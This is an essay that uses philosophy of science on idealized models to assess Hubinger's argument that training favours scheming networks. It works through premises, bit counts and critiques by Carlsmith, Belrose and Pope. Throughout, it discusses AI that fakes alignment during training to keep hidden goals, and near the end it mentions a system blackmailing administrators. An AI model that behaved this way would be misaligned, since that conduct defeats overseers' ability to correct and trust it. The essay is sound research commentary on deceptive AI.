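# When to trust conclusions drawn from idealized models of neural network training

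## Idealized models and the picture of training as a preference for simplicity

An idealized model is a description that scientists deliberately simplify or distort because the real thing is too complicated to reason about directly. Physicists use frictionless planes, and economists use markets in perfect equilibrium. Training a neural network involves an enormous number of small numerical adjustments that nobody can follow by hand, so people who want to know how the network will turn out assume instead that training picks the simplest program that fits the data. No actual training run works this way. Some conclusions drawn from this model may still hold for real networks, while others may come only from the simplification. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of both philosophy of science and machine learning.

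### How a false model can give true conclusions

A model's target system is the real thing we use the model to learn about, which here is an actual training run and the network it produces. An idealization is an assumption that the modeller includes in the model despite knowing it is false of the target system.

*Idealisation*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, uses a skydiver to illustrate the difference between an approximation and an idealization. Saying that the skydiver's speed after t seconds is roughly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, is an approximation, because it describes the real skydiver inexactly. An idealization introduces a second, imaginary skydiver who falls through a vacuum, for whom gt is exactly right, and uses that skydiver to reason about the real one. The imaginary skydiver may have properties that the real one lacks, and a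 careless reasoner can attribute those to the real one too.

The frictionless plane, which goes back to Galileo, shows how such reasoning succeeds and fails. On a slope at angle θ with no friction, a body accelerates at

a = g sin θ

Real slopes have friction. In the simple textbook treatment, friction is a fixed fraction μ of the force pressing the two surfaces together, and the acceleration becomes

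a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ)

Both formulas, with and without friction, appear in *Applications of Newton's Laws*, a University of Central Florida physics textbook chapter, and neither contains the body's mass. The frictionless model therefore implies that heavy and light snowboarders accelerate equally, which remains true with friction. It also implies that a snowboarder speeds up on any downhill slope, which is false with friction. On a 10° slope with μ at 0.20, she would gain 1.7 metres per second every second without friction, but with friction she loses 0.23 and gradually comes to a stop. On a 13° slope, the model correctly predicts that she speeds up but overstates her acceleration by a factor of about seven.

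The claim that mass doesn't affect the skier's acceleration still holds with simple friction, because that friction grows in proportion to weight and mass cancels out. It doesn't hold with every kind of friction. The University of Iowa's *Normal, Tension, and Other Examples of Forces* describes a 60 kg skier on a 25° slope with friction fixed at 45 newtons, which cuts the acceleration from 4.14 to 3.39 metres per second squared. The same 45 newtons would cut a 120 kg skier's acceleration by only half as much, so mass would matter. Whether a conclusion holds depends on what replaces the false assumption, and choosing the replacement requires some knowledge of real friction.

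The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed an account of when conclusions carry over from an idealized system to a real one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* summarizes. It treats the idealized system as a limit and requires a real system's behaviour to get closer to the ideal as its properties do. The frictionless plane meets this requirement because the formula with friction turns smoothly into the one without as μ approaches zero. It is much less obvious what would correspond to μ in a training run, or how far from zero it would be.

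### How training works and what the data leave open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and combines it with the weights through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are useless.

To train the network, engineers supply examples with the desired outputs and define a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. At each step of gradient descent, the computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation than using all of them.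 Engineers sometimes add a penalty on large weights, but nothing in the procedure measures the length of a program.

The training examples alone do not determine which function a network ends up computing. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of a few data points that lie on a straight line. The line fits them, but so do many high-order polynomials that pass through every point and swing up and down in between. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained small networks on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. The networks saw the right answer for 64 of the 128 possible inputs. Each of the other 64 could have either answer, so 2^64 functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the training data perfectly. A learner that chose among these at random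 would do no better than chance on the unseen half. The trained networks did much better than that when the function behind the data was simple, but did poorly when it was very complex.

The data alone therefore can't determine which solution training reaches. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process reach one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. It can favor some solutions without ruling out others. Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial can still bend to fit complicated data, but when the points lie along a straight line it settles on the line, because higher-order terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. In a neural network, inductive bias might come from the architecture, the random starting weights or the way gradient descent moves, and the name doesn't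 specify which.

The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a well-known experiment in which researchers trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using perhaps 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but was still at chance on the rest, presumably because it had stored the answers in something like a lookup table. Training continued, with the loss already close to its minimum, and then performance on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly perfect. The weights now contained a general method of addition based on trigonometry. The table and the general method fit the training pairs equally well, so fit alone cannot explain the switch. The general method is more compact, and training may have moved towards it for that reason, but the essay leaves this open.

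### The formula

The idealized model replaces the vague "something other than the data" with an exact rule. Let S be the training data and f a function that the network could compute. P(f) is the weight that f has before any data come in, its prior probability, and P(f | S) is the probability that training on S ends with f. Then:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example in S

P(f | S) = 0 if it does not

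P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit the data, and it serves only to make the probabilities add up to one. The data rule out the functions that don't fit and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, in the special case where a function either fits the data or doesn't.

The rule would be exactly true if networks were trained by drawing all the weights at random, keeping the network if it fits the training data, discarding it if it doesn't, and repeating. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes this procedure, which is Bayesian sampling. Nobody trains networks this way because finding a network that fits would take far too long for any serious task. Substituting this procedure for gradient descent is the first big idealization in the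 model.

The second concerns P(f). The model uses a simplicity prior, in which a function loses weight as its shortest description gets longer:

P(f) ≈ 2^(−K(f))

K(f), the description length or Kolmogorov complexity of f, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces f in a stated programming language. Its value depends partly on the language. Among the functions on 128 inputs, one that always answers "no" has a very short program, while one whose answers follow no pattern has no program much shorter than a list of its 128 answers. No general method can compute K exactly, so researchers use substitutes such as the size of a compressed file.

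For example, suppose exactly three functions fit the data, with description lengths of 10, 12 and 20 bits. The 10-bit function then gets a new training example wrong.

| Description length | Prior weight | Probability after training | Probability with the new example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 79.9% | 0 |
| 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 20.0% | 99.6% |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0.08% | 0.4% |

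The relative probability of two functions depends only on the difference in their lengths. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a 10-bit function is four times as likely as a 12-bit one, and a function of 1,000,010 bits is four times as likely as one of 1,000,012. If two functions each take about a billion bits to describe, a difference of 50 bits is negligible relative to their length, yet the formula makes the shorter one about a million billion times as likely. Arguments that rest on the formula therefore call for caution, because they can reach near-certainty from a difference in complexity too small to measure.

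The number of functions of a given length matters as well as the length itself. If 1,024 different 20-bit functions fit the original data instead of one, each is still very unlikely, but together they are as probable as the 10-bit function. The shares become 44% for the 10-bit function, 11% for the 12-bit one and 44% for the 20-bit functions as a group. This is not unusual, because the number of possible functions roughly doubles with each added bit. In their yes-or-no experiments, Mingard and colleagues found that the larger number of complex functions nearly cancelled out the lower probability of each one. Before any training data, a randomly drawn network of the standard kind was about as likely to have one level of complexity as another. So "training picks the simplest program" overstates even the idealized model, which spreads probability over every function that fits the data.

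### Where the picture comes from and why people reason from it

The formula is related to Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. The predictor considers every computer program that might have generated the data so far, gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length), discards those that the data contradict, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. If the true source is a program of N bits, the predictor makes fewer than N mistakes in total. No computer can run it, since there are infinitely many programs to consider and some of them never stop. Solomonoff's predictor averages over all the surviving programs, but a training run produces a single network. People who apply the theory to networks therefore reinterpret Solomonoff's weights, which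 he meant as degrees of belief, as the probabilities that a physical process will have particular outcomes. Solomonoff's mathematics doesn't justify this reinterpretation, so any justification has to come from facts about networks.

There is still a practical reason to want such a model. Suppose two networks give the same outputs on every training input, one because it has the goals its designers intended, the other because it is scheming, that is, behaving well in training only in order to pursue other goals later. Their loss is identical, and nothing in their training behaviour distinguishes them. In the formula both count as fitting S, so the data cancel out and the odds between them are the ratio of their prior weights, or 2 to the power of the difference in description length. Anyone who wants to predict in advance which of the two training will produce has to assume something about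 inductive bias, and the simplicity prior is the most definite assumption available. (Once a network exists, researchers can also test it on new inputs or look inside it.) The idea that real networks favour simplicity also has serious defenders. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) hypothesizes that deep networks are biased towards simple fits, and that the bias is stronger in bigger networks. But a bias towards simplicity in some sense is a much weaker claim than 2^(−K), and arguments about scheming often require more than the weaker claim.

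The question to put to any such argument is whether its conclusion is like the snowboarder's mass, which drops out with or without simple friction, or like her speeding up on every slope. It makes sense to run the checks roughly in order of cost, beginning with those that need only pen and paper:

1. Write the argument out in full, with every assumption it uses.
2. Sort the assumptions by whether replacing them could change the conclusion.
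3. Try the model on questions about networks that experiments have already answered.
4. Replace random sampling with gradient descent.
5. Replace ideal description length with the kind of simplicity that real networks favour.
6. Examine any step that borrows results about infinitely wide networks.
7. See whether models with different false assumptions lead to the same conclusion.
8. Change one factor at a time in real training runs and watch whether the outcome changes.

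## Writing out the argument and its assumptions

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, contains a much-cited argument that training favours scheming. Hubinger argues separately for two ways training might work. If path dependence is high, the result depends on the route training takes. If it is low, every training run on the same data ends at essentially the same simple solution. This section uses the argument for low path dependence, because Hubinger leaned slightly towards that case and it is close to the idealized model of the previous section.

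Stating an argument formally catches mistakes in the reasoning, as a proof checker does, but the assumptions could still be wrong. Hubinger made this point in the comments under Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a critique of arguments like this one. The remedy is to put each assumption next to the step that uses it.

### The argument in numbered premises

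Suppose engineers train a network to do something complicated, and three different networks would all do it perfectly throughout training. Hubinger explains how they differ with an analogy from another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, perhaps mathematics, but he follows it to stay out of hell.

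A network like Jesus has the training objective itself as its goal. A network like Luther has a pointer, a goal that refers to something the network already knows about ("whatever these people want") without describing it. A network like Pascal is a schemer.

Hubinger then imagines that each network has three parts: a world model, which contains the network's information about the world; an optimizer, which computes how to reach a goal; and the goal. The argument goes as follows.

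| | Premise | False assumption it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every network that training could end with behaves perfectly in training, and to do so it must fully understand what its designers want. | Training reaches a perfect fit on data rich enough to force full understanding. The data are fixed in advance. |
| 2 | Which of these networks comes out depends only on their prior weights. | Training draws at random from a prior. |
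| 3 | Each extra bit of description halves a network's prior weight. | Simplicity is description length. Computation costs nothing. |
| 4 | A network's description length is the length of its world model plus its optimizer plus its goal. | Goals are separable parts. |
| 5 | The world model and the optimizer are equally long in all three networks. | Full understanding and separable goals, as above. |
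| 6 | An aligned network's goal must contain the full objective, or a pointer that picks it out in every situation. Either gets longer as the objective gets more complex. | None |
| 7 | A schemer's goal can be any simple long-term goal, and its length doesn't depend on the objective. | None |
| 8 | So if the objective is complex enough, training will almost certainly produce a schemer. | Follows from 1 to 7 |

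Premises 6 and 7 contain no idealization, so someone could reject either of them without objecting to idealized models. Premise 7, for instance, requires that almost any long-term goal would lead a network to behave well in training. Hubinger argues that a network with such a goal, if it understands its situation, will see that behaving well now preserves the goal until it has a chance to act on it. But training might keep changing the network's goals however well it behaved, in which case it would have little reason to scheme.

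Premise 6 is also not obvious, since one might expect a pointer to be very short. Hubinger's example is a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This is a short pointer to its mother, but it fails if the duckling sees a person first. A pointer that works in every case has to specify more. Similarly, a pointer to "what the designers want" might actually pick out whatever a certain computer stores, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says, and sufficiently varied training would expose the difference.

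The conclusion applies only to complex objectives. If the full objective took 40 bits to write down and the simplest long-term goal took 50, the aligned network would be about a thousand times as likely as the schemer. Hubinger was less worried about language models that only learn to predict text, because predicting text is a fairly simple objective.

### What the premises assume

In the talk, Hubinger calls the clean version of the story "almost certainly false" and predicts that real networks will be a mess. It helps to know what each false assumption leaves out, because they are false in different ways.

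Drawing at random from a prior is the Bayesian sampling described in the previous section, which leaves out gradient descent. Hubinger's main evidence that this omission matters little comes from Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often each procedure arrives at a given function and found fairly similar probabilities.

Description length is only one possible meaning of "simple." Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a book-length report on whether advanced AI systems will scheme, distinguishes two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The other is the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers to count weights, because gradient descent has to work with them and the count doesn't depend on a choice of programming language. He also warns against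 calling an outcome "simple" merely because it has a high prior probability, since the claim that simple outcomes are likely would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about networks from it.

Networks may favour simple accounts of the world because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so simple accounts predict well. This explanation gives no reason to expect them to favour simple goals too. A goal doesn't predict anything, and as Carlsmith points out, there are no "true goals" for a simple goal to match.

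The assumption of full understanding comes from imagining that training never ends. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin exposes the mistake. Hubinger imagines engineers repeating this for every kind of mistake until no mistaken goal remains. Real engineers stop much earlier, and Carlsmith cites the researcher Rohin Shah's observation that current models don't fit their data perfectly.

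This assumption rules out several other possible outcomes of training. Besides schemers and networks with the intended goal, Carlsmith's list of candidates includes networks that want reward for its own sake and networks with a mistaken goal that happened to score perfectly in training. These last two kinds are neither aligned nor scheming, so even if a schemer were far more likely than an aligned network, it wouldn't follow that training will probably produce a schemer.

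The least realistic assumption may be that a network's goal can be separated from its other parts. Hubinger says that real models probably won't be built this way and uses the three-part picture because it is easy to analyse. If a network's behaviour comes from a tangle of habits and rules of thumb, some more like skills and others more like wishes, then it has no single component that we could call the goal and measure in bits.

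The formula also leaves out running time, which can be long even for a short program. A schemer needs some extra reasoning to get from "I want gold coins eventually" to "I should do well in training now". Hubinger treats speed as a separate bias that counts against schemers, but he expects it to weaken as developers build more capable networks.

Finally, the formula assumes that the training data don't depend on the network. In reinforcement learning they do, because the network acts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the network never tries an action, training can't correct that action. An audience member asked about a network that can influence its own future training. Hubinger replied that this basically changes nothing, because we can count as training everything that happens before the network first gets an opportunity to do something catastrophic. That defines when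 training ends, but the data before that point still depend on what the network did, and the formula doesn't account for this.

### A case with numbers

Suppose the full objective takes 1,000 bits, a pointer to it takes 300 and the simplest long-term goal takes 50. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The world model and the optimizer have the same length in every network, so they cancel. In the second column of numbers, the schemer also needs 300 bits of machinery that the other networks don't, perhaps for judging when it is safe to stop pretending.

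| Network | Bits beyond the shared parts | The same, if scheming needs 300 bits of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pointer | 300 | 300 |
| Schemer | 50 | 350 |
| Most likely | Schemer, 2^250 times as likely as the pointer network | Pointer network, 2^50 times as likely as the schemer |

2^250 is roughly a 2 followed by 75 zeros, and 2^50 is about a million billion. So 300 bits of machinery, equivalent to less than 40 characters of ordinary text, change the model's prediction from near-certainty that training produces a schemer to near-certainty that it doesn't. The break-even point is 250 bits. At 240 bits the schemer is about a thousand times as likely as the pointer network, and at 260 bits the ratio is reversed.

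An error of k bits in the estimates multiplies the odds by 2^k. Suppose someone estimates the pointer at 300 bits and is off by 20%, or 60 bits. That would be an excellent estimate, since nobody has ever measured this quantity, but the odds would still be wrong by a factor of 2^60, or about a billion billion.

The argument is just as sensitive to premise 5. If the world model takes a billion bits, a schemer whose world model is longer by one part in four million loses its entire advantage.

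The exponent also doesn't measure how confident we should be. Suppose we estimate that the schemer's description is 250 bits shorter than the pointer network's, and our uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 bits. Then there is about an 89% chance that the schemer's description is shorter. The probability of getting the schemer and not the pointer network is also about 89%, because the formula turns almost any difference in length into near-certainty about which one we get. The remaining doubt is about which description is shorter, and the formula doesn't help us determine that.

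People in this debate are far less confident than the formula would suggest. In the comments under the talk, Hubinger put the chance that scheming eventually appears at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments forever, but asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Carlsmith gives about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce scheming in a goal-directed system that understands its situation. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. They were estimating somewhat different things, but the gap between their estimates is far too wide for that to be the main reason.

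Hubinger also says he is unsure how large the difference in bits is. He describes alignment researchers as being some number of bits "underwater". A fairly modest change to training might be enough if the difference is 10 bits, but if it is 10,000, we might have to rethink how training works altogether.

### Where the extra reasoning is stored

An audience member asked Hubinger whether a schemer must be more complex, since it has its own goals and also has to model the training process. Hubinger said no, because a schemer works out that it should behave well, and what good behaviour would be, each time it runs. This reasoning happens in the activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. The weights only have to contain the goal, the knowledge and the ability to plan, and the other networks need knowledge and planning too.

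Chess programs show that this is possible. A chess program contains the rules and a method of search, and it can find brilliant moves that are not written in its code. If scheming works like this, the table should list zero bits for machinery instead of 300, and the schemer is again ahead by a factor of 2^250.

I think the reply succeeds against the claim that a schemer must be more complex. It doesn't show that the extra cost is zero.

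The optimizer has to be general enough to do this reasoning without extra help, and Carlsmith suspects it might not be. Reasoning about the value of reward, or about when to stop cooperating, could require weights of its own. A network might also store the conclusion "do well in training" to avoid deriving it each time, which would take up space just as a goal would. With the numbers above, the total only has to reach 250 bits.

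A commenter under Hubinger's talk raised a different and probably more serious objection. To look aligned, a schemer has to aim at the training objective while it plans. Its world model must therefore contain a full specification of that objective and some way for the optimizer to refer to it. But all the networks have the same world model under premise 5, so an aligned network could use the same reference as its goal. Its pointer should then take about as few bits as the schemer's goal does. In the worked case, the pointer would fall from 300 bits to somewhere near 50, and the advantage of scheming would mostly disappear.

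Carlsmith reaches a similar view by asking how much longer a pointer to a complicated concept needs to be. Wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may take more learning to understand than pleasure does, but someone who understands both doesn't seem to need anything more to pursue wabi-sabi. The pointers would differ in length only if the network stored its concepts in something like a numbered list, with some goals nearer the top. Carlsmith imagines the intended objective at position 12,634 and some goal that leads to scheming among the first 100. Writing 12,634 takes 14 binary digits and 100 takes 7, so the schemer's pointer would be about 7 bits shorter, making the schemer 128 times as likely. If the schemer needed 8 bits of extra machinery, the result would reverse.

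Carlsmith also puts a rough ceiling on the saving. Even if a network had 2^50 concepts, each could have a different 50-bit label, so a typical pointer would need at most 50 bits. At one weight per bit, 50 bits is one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a network with a trillion weights, and he concludes that the simplicity advantage of scheming is plausibly very small.

Under the simplicity prior, though, saving 50 bits is a decisive advantage, whatever the size of the network. Carlsmith considers the same saving minor because he thinks of weights as a resource. A network that saves 50 of them can use them for something else, which will hardly affect its performance. So someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate still has to decide whether real training is anywhere near as sensitive to length as the prior implies, and the argument for scheming depends heavily on the answer.

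The argument also implies that schemers would have strange goals. If training strongly prefers the simplest goal and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to its training. Carlsmith's example is a network that trains on collecting gold coins and ends up wanting to maximize hydrogen. He finds this hard to believe. Concepts that come up often in training may be simpler for the network to use as goals, which would favor goals related to gold coins over hydrogen. But this would also favor the schemer's competitors, models that pursue the intended objective or the reward, because those two concepts come up more than almost anything else.

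### Counting goals and measuring them

Hubinger introduces the simplicity argument with a counting argument: there is essentially one way to be Jesus, several ways to be Luther, and a huge number of ways to be Pascal, because Pascal can care about anything. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern, in which we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

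The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, concludes that training probably produces a schemer because more of the networks that do well in training are schemers than non-schemers. The inference works if every network is equally likely, but Carlsmith sees no good reason to assume that. In a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay, he imagines that Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is. Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants should affect the estimate, but not by much if Bob loves Mexican food.

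Another of Carlsmith's examples concerns how much selection a training run can do. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal that does well in training. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But in the idealized model, all these networks have exactly the same loss, so no number of steps would separate them. Carlsmith hopes that in real training their losses differ, because the extra reasoning makes schemers perform slightly worse.

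Counting goals and measuring their length may look like two independent reasons to expect scheming. Under a simplicity prior they are mostly the same reason. Hubinger showed this in a reply to Belrose and Pope, who had objected that such arguments would equally predict that networks merely memorize their training data. The reply even grants that the shortest aligned goal is shorter than any particular schemer's goal. With numbers like the ones above, suppose that the pointer takes 300 bits and that every schemer's goal takes 450: 50 to say "pursue the following in the long term", and 400 to say what. Each schemer is much less likely than the pointer network. But there are 2^400 ways to fill in the last part, and their combined weight is

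2^400 × 2^(−450) = 2^(−50)

The pointer network has a weight of 2^(−300), so the schemers as a group outweigh it by a factor of 2^250, just as a single schemer with a 50-bit goal would. Saying that there are 2^400 possible goals is equivalent to saying that 400 bits are free to take any value.

This calculation assumes that all 2^400 ways of filling in the goal produce something that would motivate scheming. If only one in 2^300 did, 2^100 schemers would remain, with a combined weight of 2^(−350), and the pointer network would outweigh them by a factor of 2^50. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how many possible goals are coherent, long-term and ambitious enough to make scheming worthwhile, not just the claim that schemers "can want anything".

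Adding the count to the simplicity argument as further evidence would count the same consideration twice. Outside the simplicity prior, the two arguments can lead to different conclusions. The strict counting argument weights every network equally, regardless of length, so it needs a separate defence. Hubinger accepts that the inductive biases of real networks don't depend only on simplicity, but considers simplicity a reasonable first assumption. One of the critique's authors replied that there is no reason to expect reasoning about idealized computer programs to apply to neural networks at all.

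Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, the hazy counting argument. He argues that many different goals would lead to scheming and nobody has given a strong reason why training would avoid all of them, so we should take the possibility seriously. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal" but says it is the one that actually moves him. It doesn't use the formula, so showing that real networks don't follow a simplicity prior wouldn't refute it. But it only has force while we know little about what training favours, and Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about this could quickly outweigh it.

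## Sorting the assumptions by whether they could change the conclusion

Hubinger's argument relies on about half a dozen assumptions that he and his critics agree are false. Its conclusion could still be right, just as a model that falsely assumes a frictionless plane still gets the snowboarder's mass right. We need to know which assumptions would change the conclusion if we replaced them with more accurate ones. Philosophers of science have proposed several ways to find out, although at least one of them thinks that the assumptions in many models can't be separated and tested this way.

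### Factors that make no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens divides an idealized model into two parts. One part describes the factors that make a difference to the outcome, and it has to be true. The other part is false, but does no harm as long as it distorts only factors that make no difference. A factor makes a difference if the outcome no longer follows when we remove that factor from a correct causal model of the system. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice 2018) describes versions of this view as standard in the field, then argues against it.

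Strevens's example is Boyle's law, which states that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Textbook derivations assume that the molecules never collide, although real ones collide all the time. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, work through the slightly more general ideal gas law:

1. Add up e^(−E/kT) over all possible states of the gas, where E is the energy of the state, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. Call the total Z.
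2. Assume that the N molecules have no effect on each other. Each can then be anywhere in the volume V regardless of the others, so Z = V^N f(T)^N, where f(T) depends only on temperature.
3. The pressure P is kT times the rate at which ln Z grows with V. That rate is N/V, so PV = NkT, which is the ideal gas law.
4. Now drop the false assumption. The same method gives PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …, where B comes from forces between pairs of molecules, C from triplets, and so on.
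5. In a thin gas V is large, so everything after the 1 nearly vanishes and the ideal gas law returns.

Steps 4 and 5 justify step 2. We need them because we can't learn that a factor doesn't matter from a model that leaves it out. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that if the interactions hadn't dropped out in steps 4 and 5, we would have wrongly concluded from the idealized derivation that they were irrelevant.

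The assumption also stops being harmless when conditions change. In carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, forces between molecules lower the pressure by about half a percent. When the gas is squeezed into a twentieth of the volume, they lower it by about 10%. When it is squeezed much further, it turns into a liquid, which the ideal gas law can't describe. The philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober therefore treat harmlessness as a matter of degree, and call an idealization harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the predicted value much.

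How inaccurate an assumption can be before it matters depends on the conclusion. In the earlier example, a schemer's goal took 50 bits and a pointer to the real objective took 300. Suppose real training is a hundred times less sensitive to length than the formula, so that each extra bit makes a network 0.7% less likely instead of half as likely. The schemer would still be more likely, but by about 6 to 1 instead of 2^250 to 1. So the claim that schemers have an edge doesn't depend on the exact halving rule, but the claim that training will almost certainly produce one does.

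The assumption that every network has an equally long world model and optimizer is riskier. With the 300 bits of extra machinery from that worked case, training favors the pointer network whether it is very sensitive to length or only slightly.

Strevens's test is hard to apply to networks because it requires a correct causal model to remove factors from. Physicists have such a model for gases, but nobody has one for how training shapes a network's goals, so for now the test is mostly useful for deciding what evidence to look for.

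### What a false assumption might be claiming

Scientists also idealize for different reasons, which *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) sorts into three groups. Sometimes they want a calculation they can do, and expect to put the missing details back later. Ernan McMullin called this Galilean idealization. Sometimes they want to isolate the few causes that matter most, as in the gas with no collisions. And sometimes, as in weather forecasting, they keep several incompatible models because no single one does everything they need.

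Hubinger's argument includes all three kinds of assumption. His division of a network into three parts is a convenience. His treatment of description length as the main thing that decides between networks is a claim about core causes. He also gives one argument that assumes high path dependence and another that assumes low, without expecting either to describe real training exactly. We can accept the three-part division as a convenience without accepting that length is the main cause.

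Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, develops a related distinction that goes back to Alan Musgrave. Suppose an economist assumes that a country has no foreign trade. The assumption is false, but the economist might be using it to make one of four claims that could be true:

- The country's trade is too small to matter for the question (negligibility).
- The model applies only to countries that trade very little (applicability).
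- Leaving trade out makes the mathematics manageable (tractability).
- A later version of the model will put trade back in (early step).

These need different kinds of support. Trade figures are relevant to the first two. The third could be true even of a country whose economy depends entirely on exports, and the fourth is only a promise.

The assumption that the training data are fixed in advance can be read as a limit on where the argument applies. On that reading, it fits a language model that learns from a fixed collection of documents. But Hubinger is more worried about reinforcement learning, where the network influences its own training data. To use the argument there, he needs the negligibility claim, that this influence is too weak to change which kind of network training produces.

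People in an argument can easily move from one reading of an assumption to another without noticing. In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger defended a pure simplicity bias as a first-pass assumption, which sounds like an early step. He also wrote that there are many ways to make the formalism more realistic and that he thought most of them don't change the conclusion. This second statement is a negligibility claim, which is much stronger. He invited anyone with a mathematical model that gives a different answer to present it. Another commenter objected that finding a fault in a model and supplying a better one are separate tasks. I think the commenter is right, because a model doesn't become reliable just because nobody has built a better one.

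The economist Milton Friedman gave a common defence of idealized models in 1953, when he compared the assumption that firms maximize profit to the vacuum in Galileo's law of falling bodies. He argued that economists may assume perfect maximizers just as physicists may assume a vacuum. Mäki objects that profit-seeking corresponds to gravity, not the vacuum, because it is the force that the theory is about. Assuming a vacuum removes a disturbance, air resistance, and the equivalent in economics is assuming that firms have no motives besides profit.

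The argument about training assumes unlimited computation and fixed data, which remove complications, as assuming a vacuum does when we model a falling object. It also assumes that training favours short descriptions. This assumption is like gravity, because it supplies the effect that the argument relies on. Frictionless planes and ideal gases are good precedents for removing complications, but they give us no reason to believe that training favours short descriptions. If real training has no such tendency, the simplicity argument fails even as an approximation.

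Scientists often skip this kind of sorting. The philosopher Angela Potochnik describes idealization in science as "rampant and unchecked", but she mostly accepts it because researchers often want a causal pattern that people can understand more than a complete account. *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* (Rice, 2019) reports that she still requires an explanation to include every factor that significantly affects the probability of the outcome. This is a demanding condition for an argument about how likely scheming is.

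### Models that don't come apart

All these accounts assume that we can separate a model's true parts from its false ones, but Rice thinks we often can't. To justify a model piece by piece, he argues, we have to be able to separate the relevant factors in the real system from the irrelevant ones, and what the model's accurate parts contribute from what its inaccurate parts contribute. The accurate parts also have to match the relevant factors, so that the inaccurate parts distort only what is irrelevant. He says that many of the best models in science fail these conditions.

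One of Rice's examples is a simple model of fluids. It consists of points on a hexagonal grid, which can move in only six directions and turn by 60 degrees when they collide in certain ways. The model gets the particles, their movements and their interactions wrong, yet it reproduces many of the ways real fluids flow.

His main example is phase transitions, such as a piece of iron becoming magnetic as it cools. In hot iron, no direction is special. Below a certain temperature, the atoms line up in one direction, and this loss of symmetry causes the transition. In the standard theory, a finite number of particles produces only smooth changes, so physicists let the number of particles go to infinity to get a sharp transition. They therefore misdescribe how the symmetry breaks, which is the difference-making process. They can't remove the false assumption, because the mathematical technique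 that reveals which details are irrelevant needs the infinite limit.

Rice concludes that such models are distorted as wholes, and that something else must justify them. He proposes universality, which means that physically very different systems can share the same large-scale behaviour. We can then learn about water from a grid of points because the differences between them don't affect how they flow.

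One reply is that a very large finite magnet behaves almost exactly like the infinite one, so physicists may need the infinite result only as an approximation. The philosopher John Norton has developed this distinction between approximation and idealization. Sullivan and Khalifa would add that everything we learn from an idealized model comes from the parts that are close to the truth, while the false parts just make the work easier.

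Rice's description fits Hubinger's argument well, whoever is right about magnets. Four of the seven premises refer to the goal as a part with its own length, and without such a part they would describe nothing. The assumption that goals are separable therefore can't be corrected later by adding a term.

Belrose and Pope argue that we might not learn much about a system from knowing that it has a separate goal. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second program estimates how likely each plan is to cause a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. Avoiding lawsuits is its explicit goal, stored in one place. They think that if the system searched through more and more plans, it would find ones that happen to get mistakenly low scores, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather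 than start blackmailing the administrators into cancelling all surgery.

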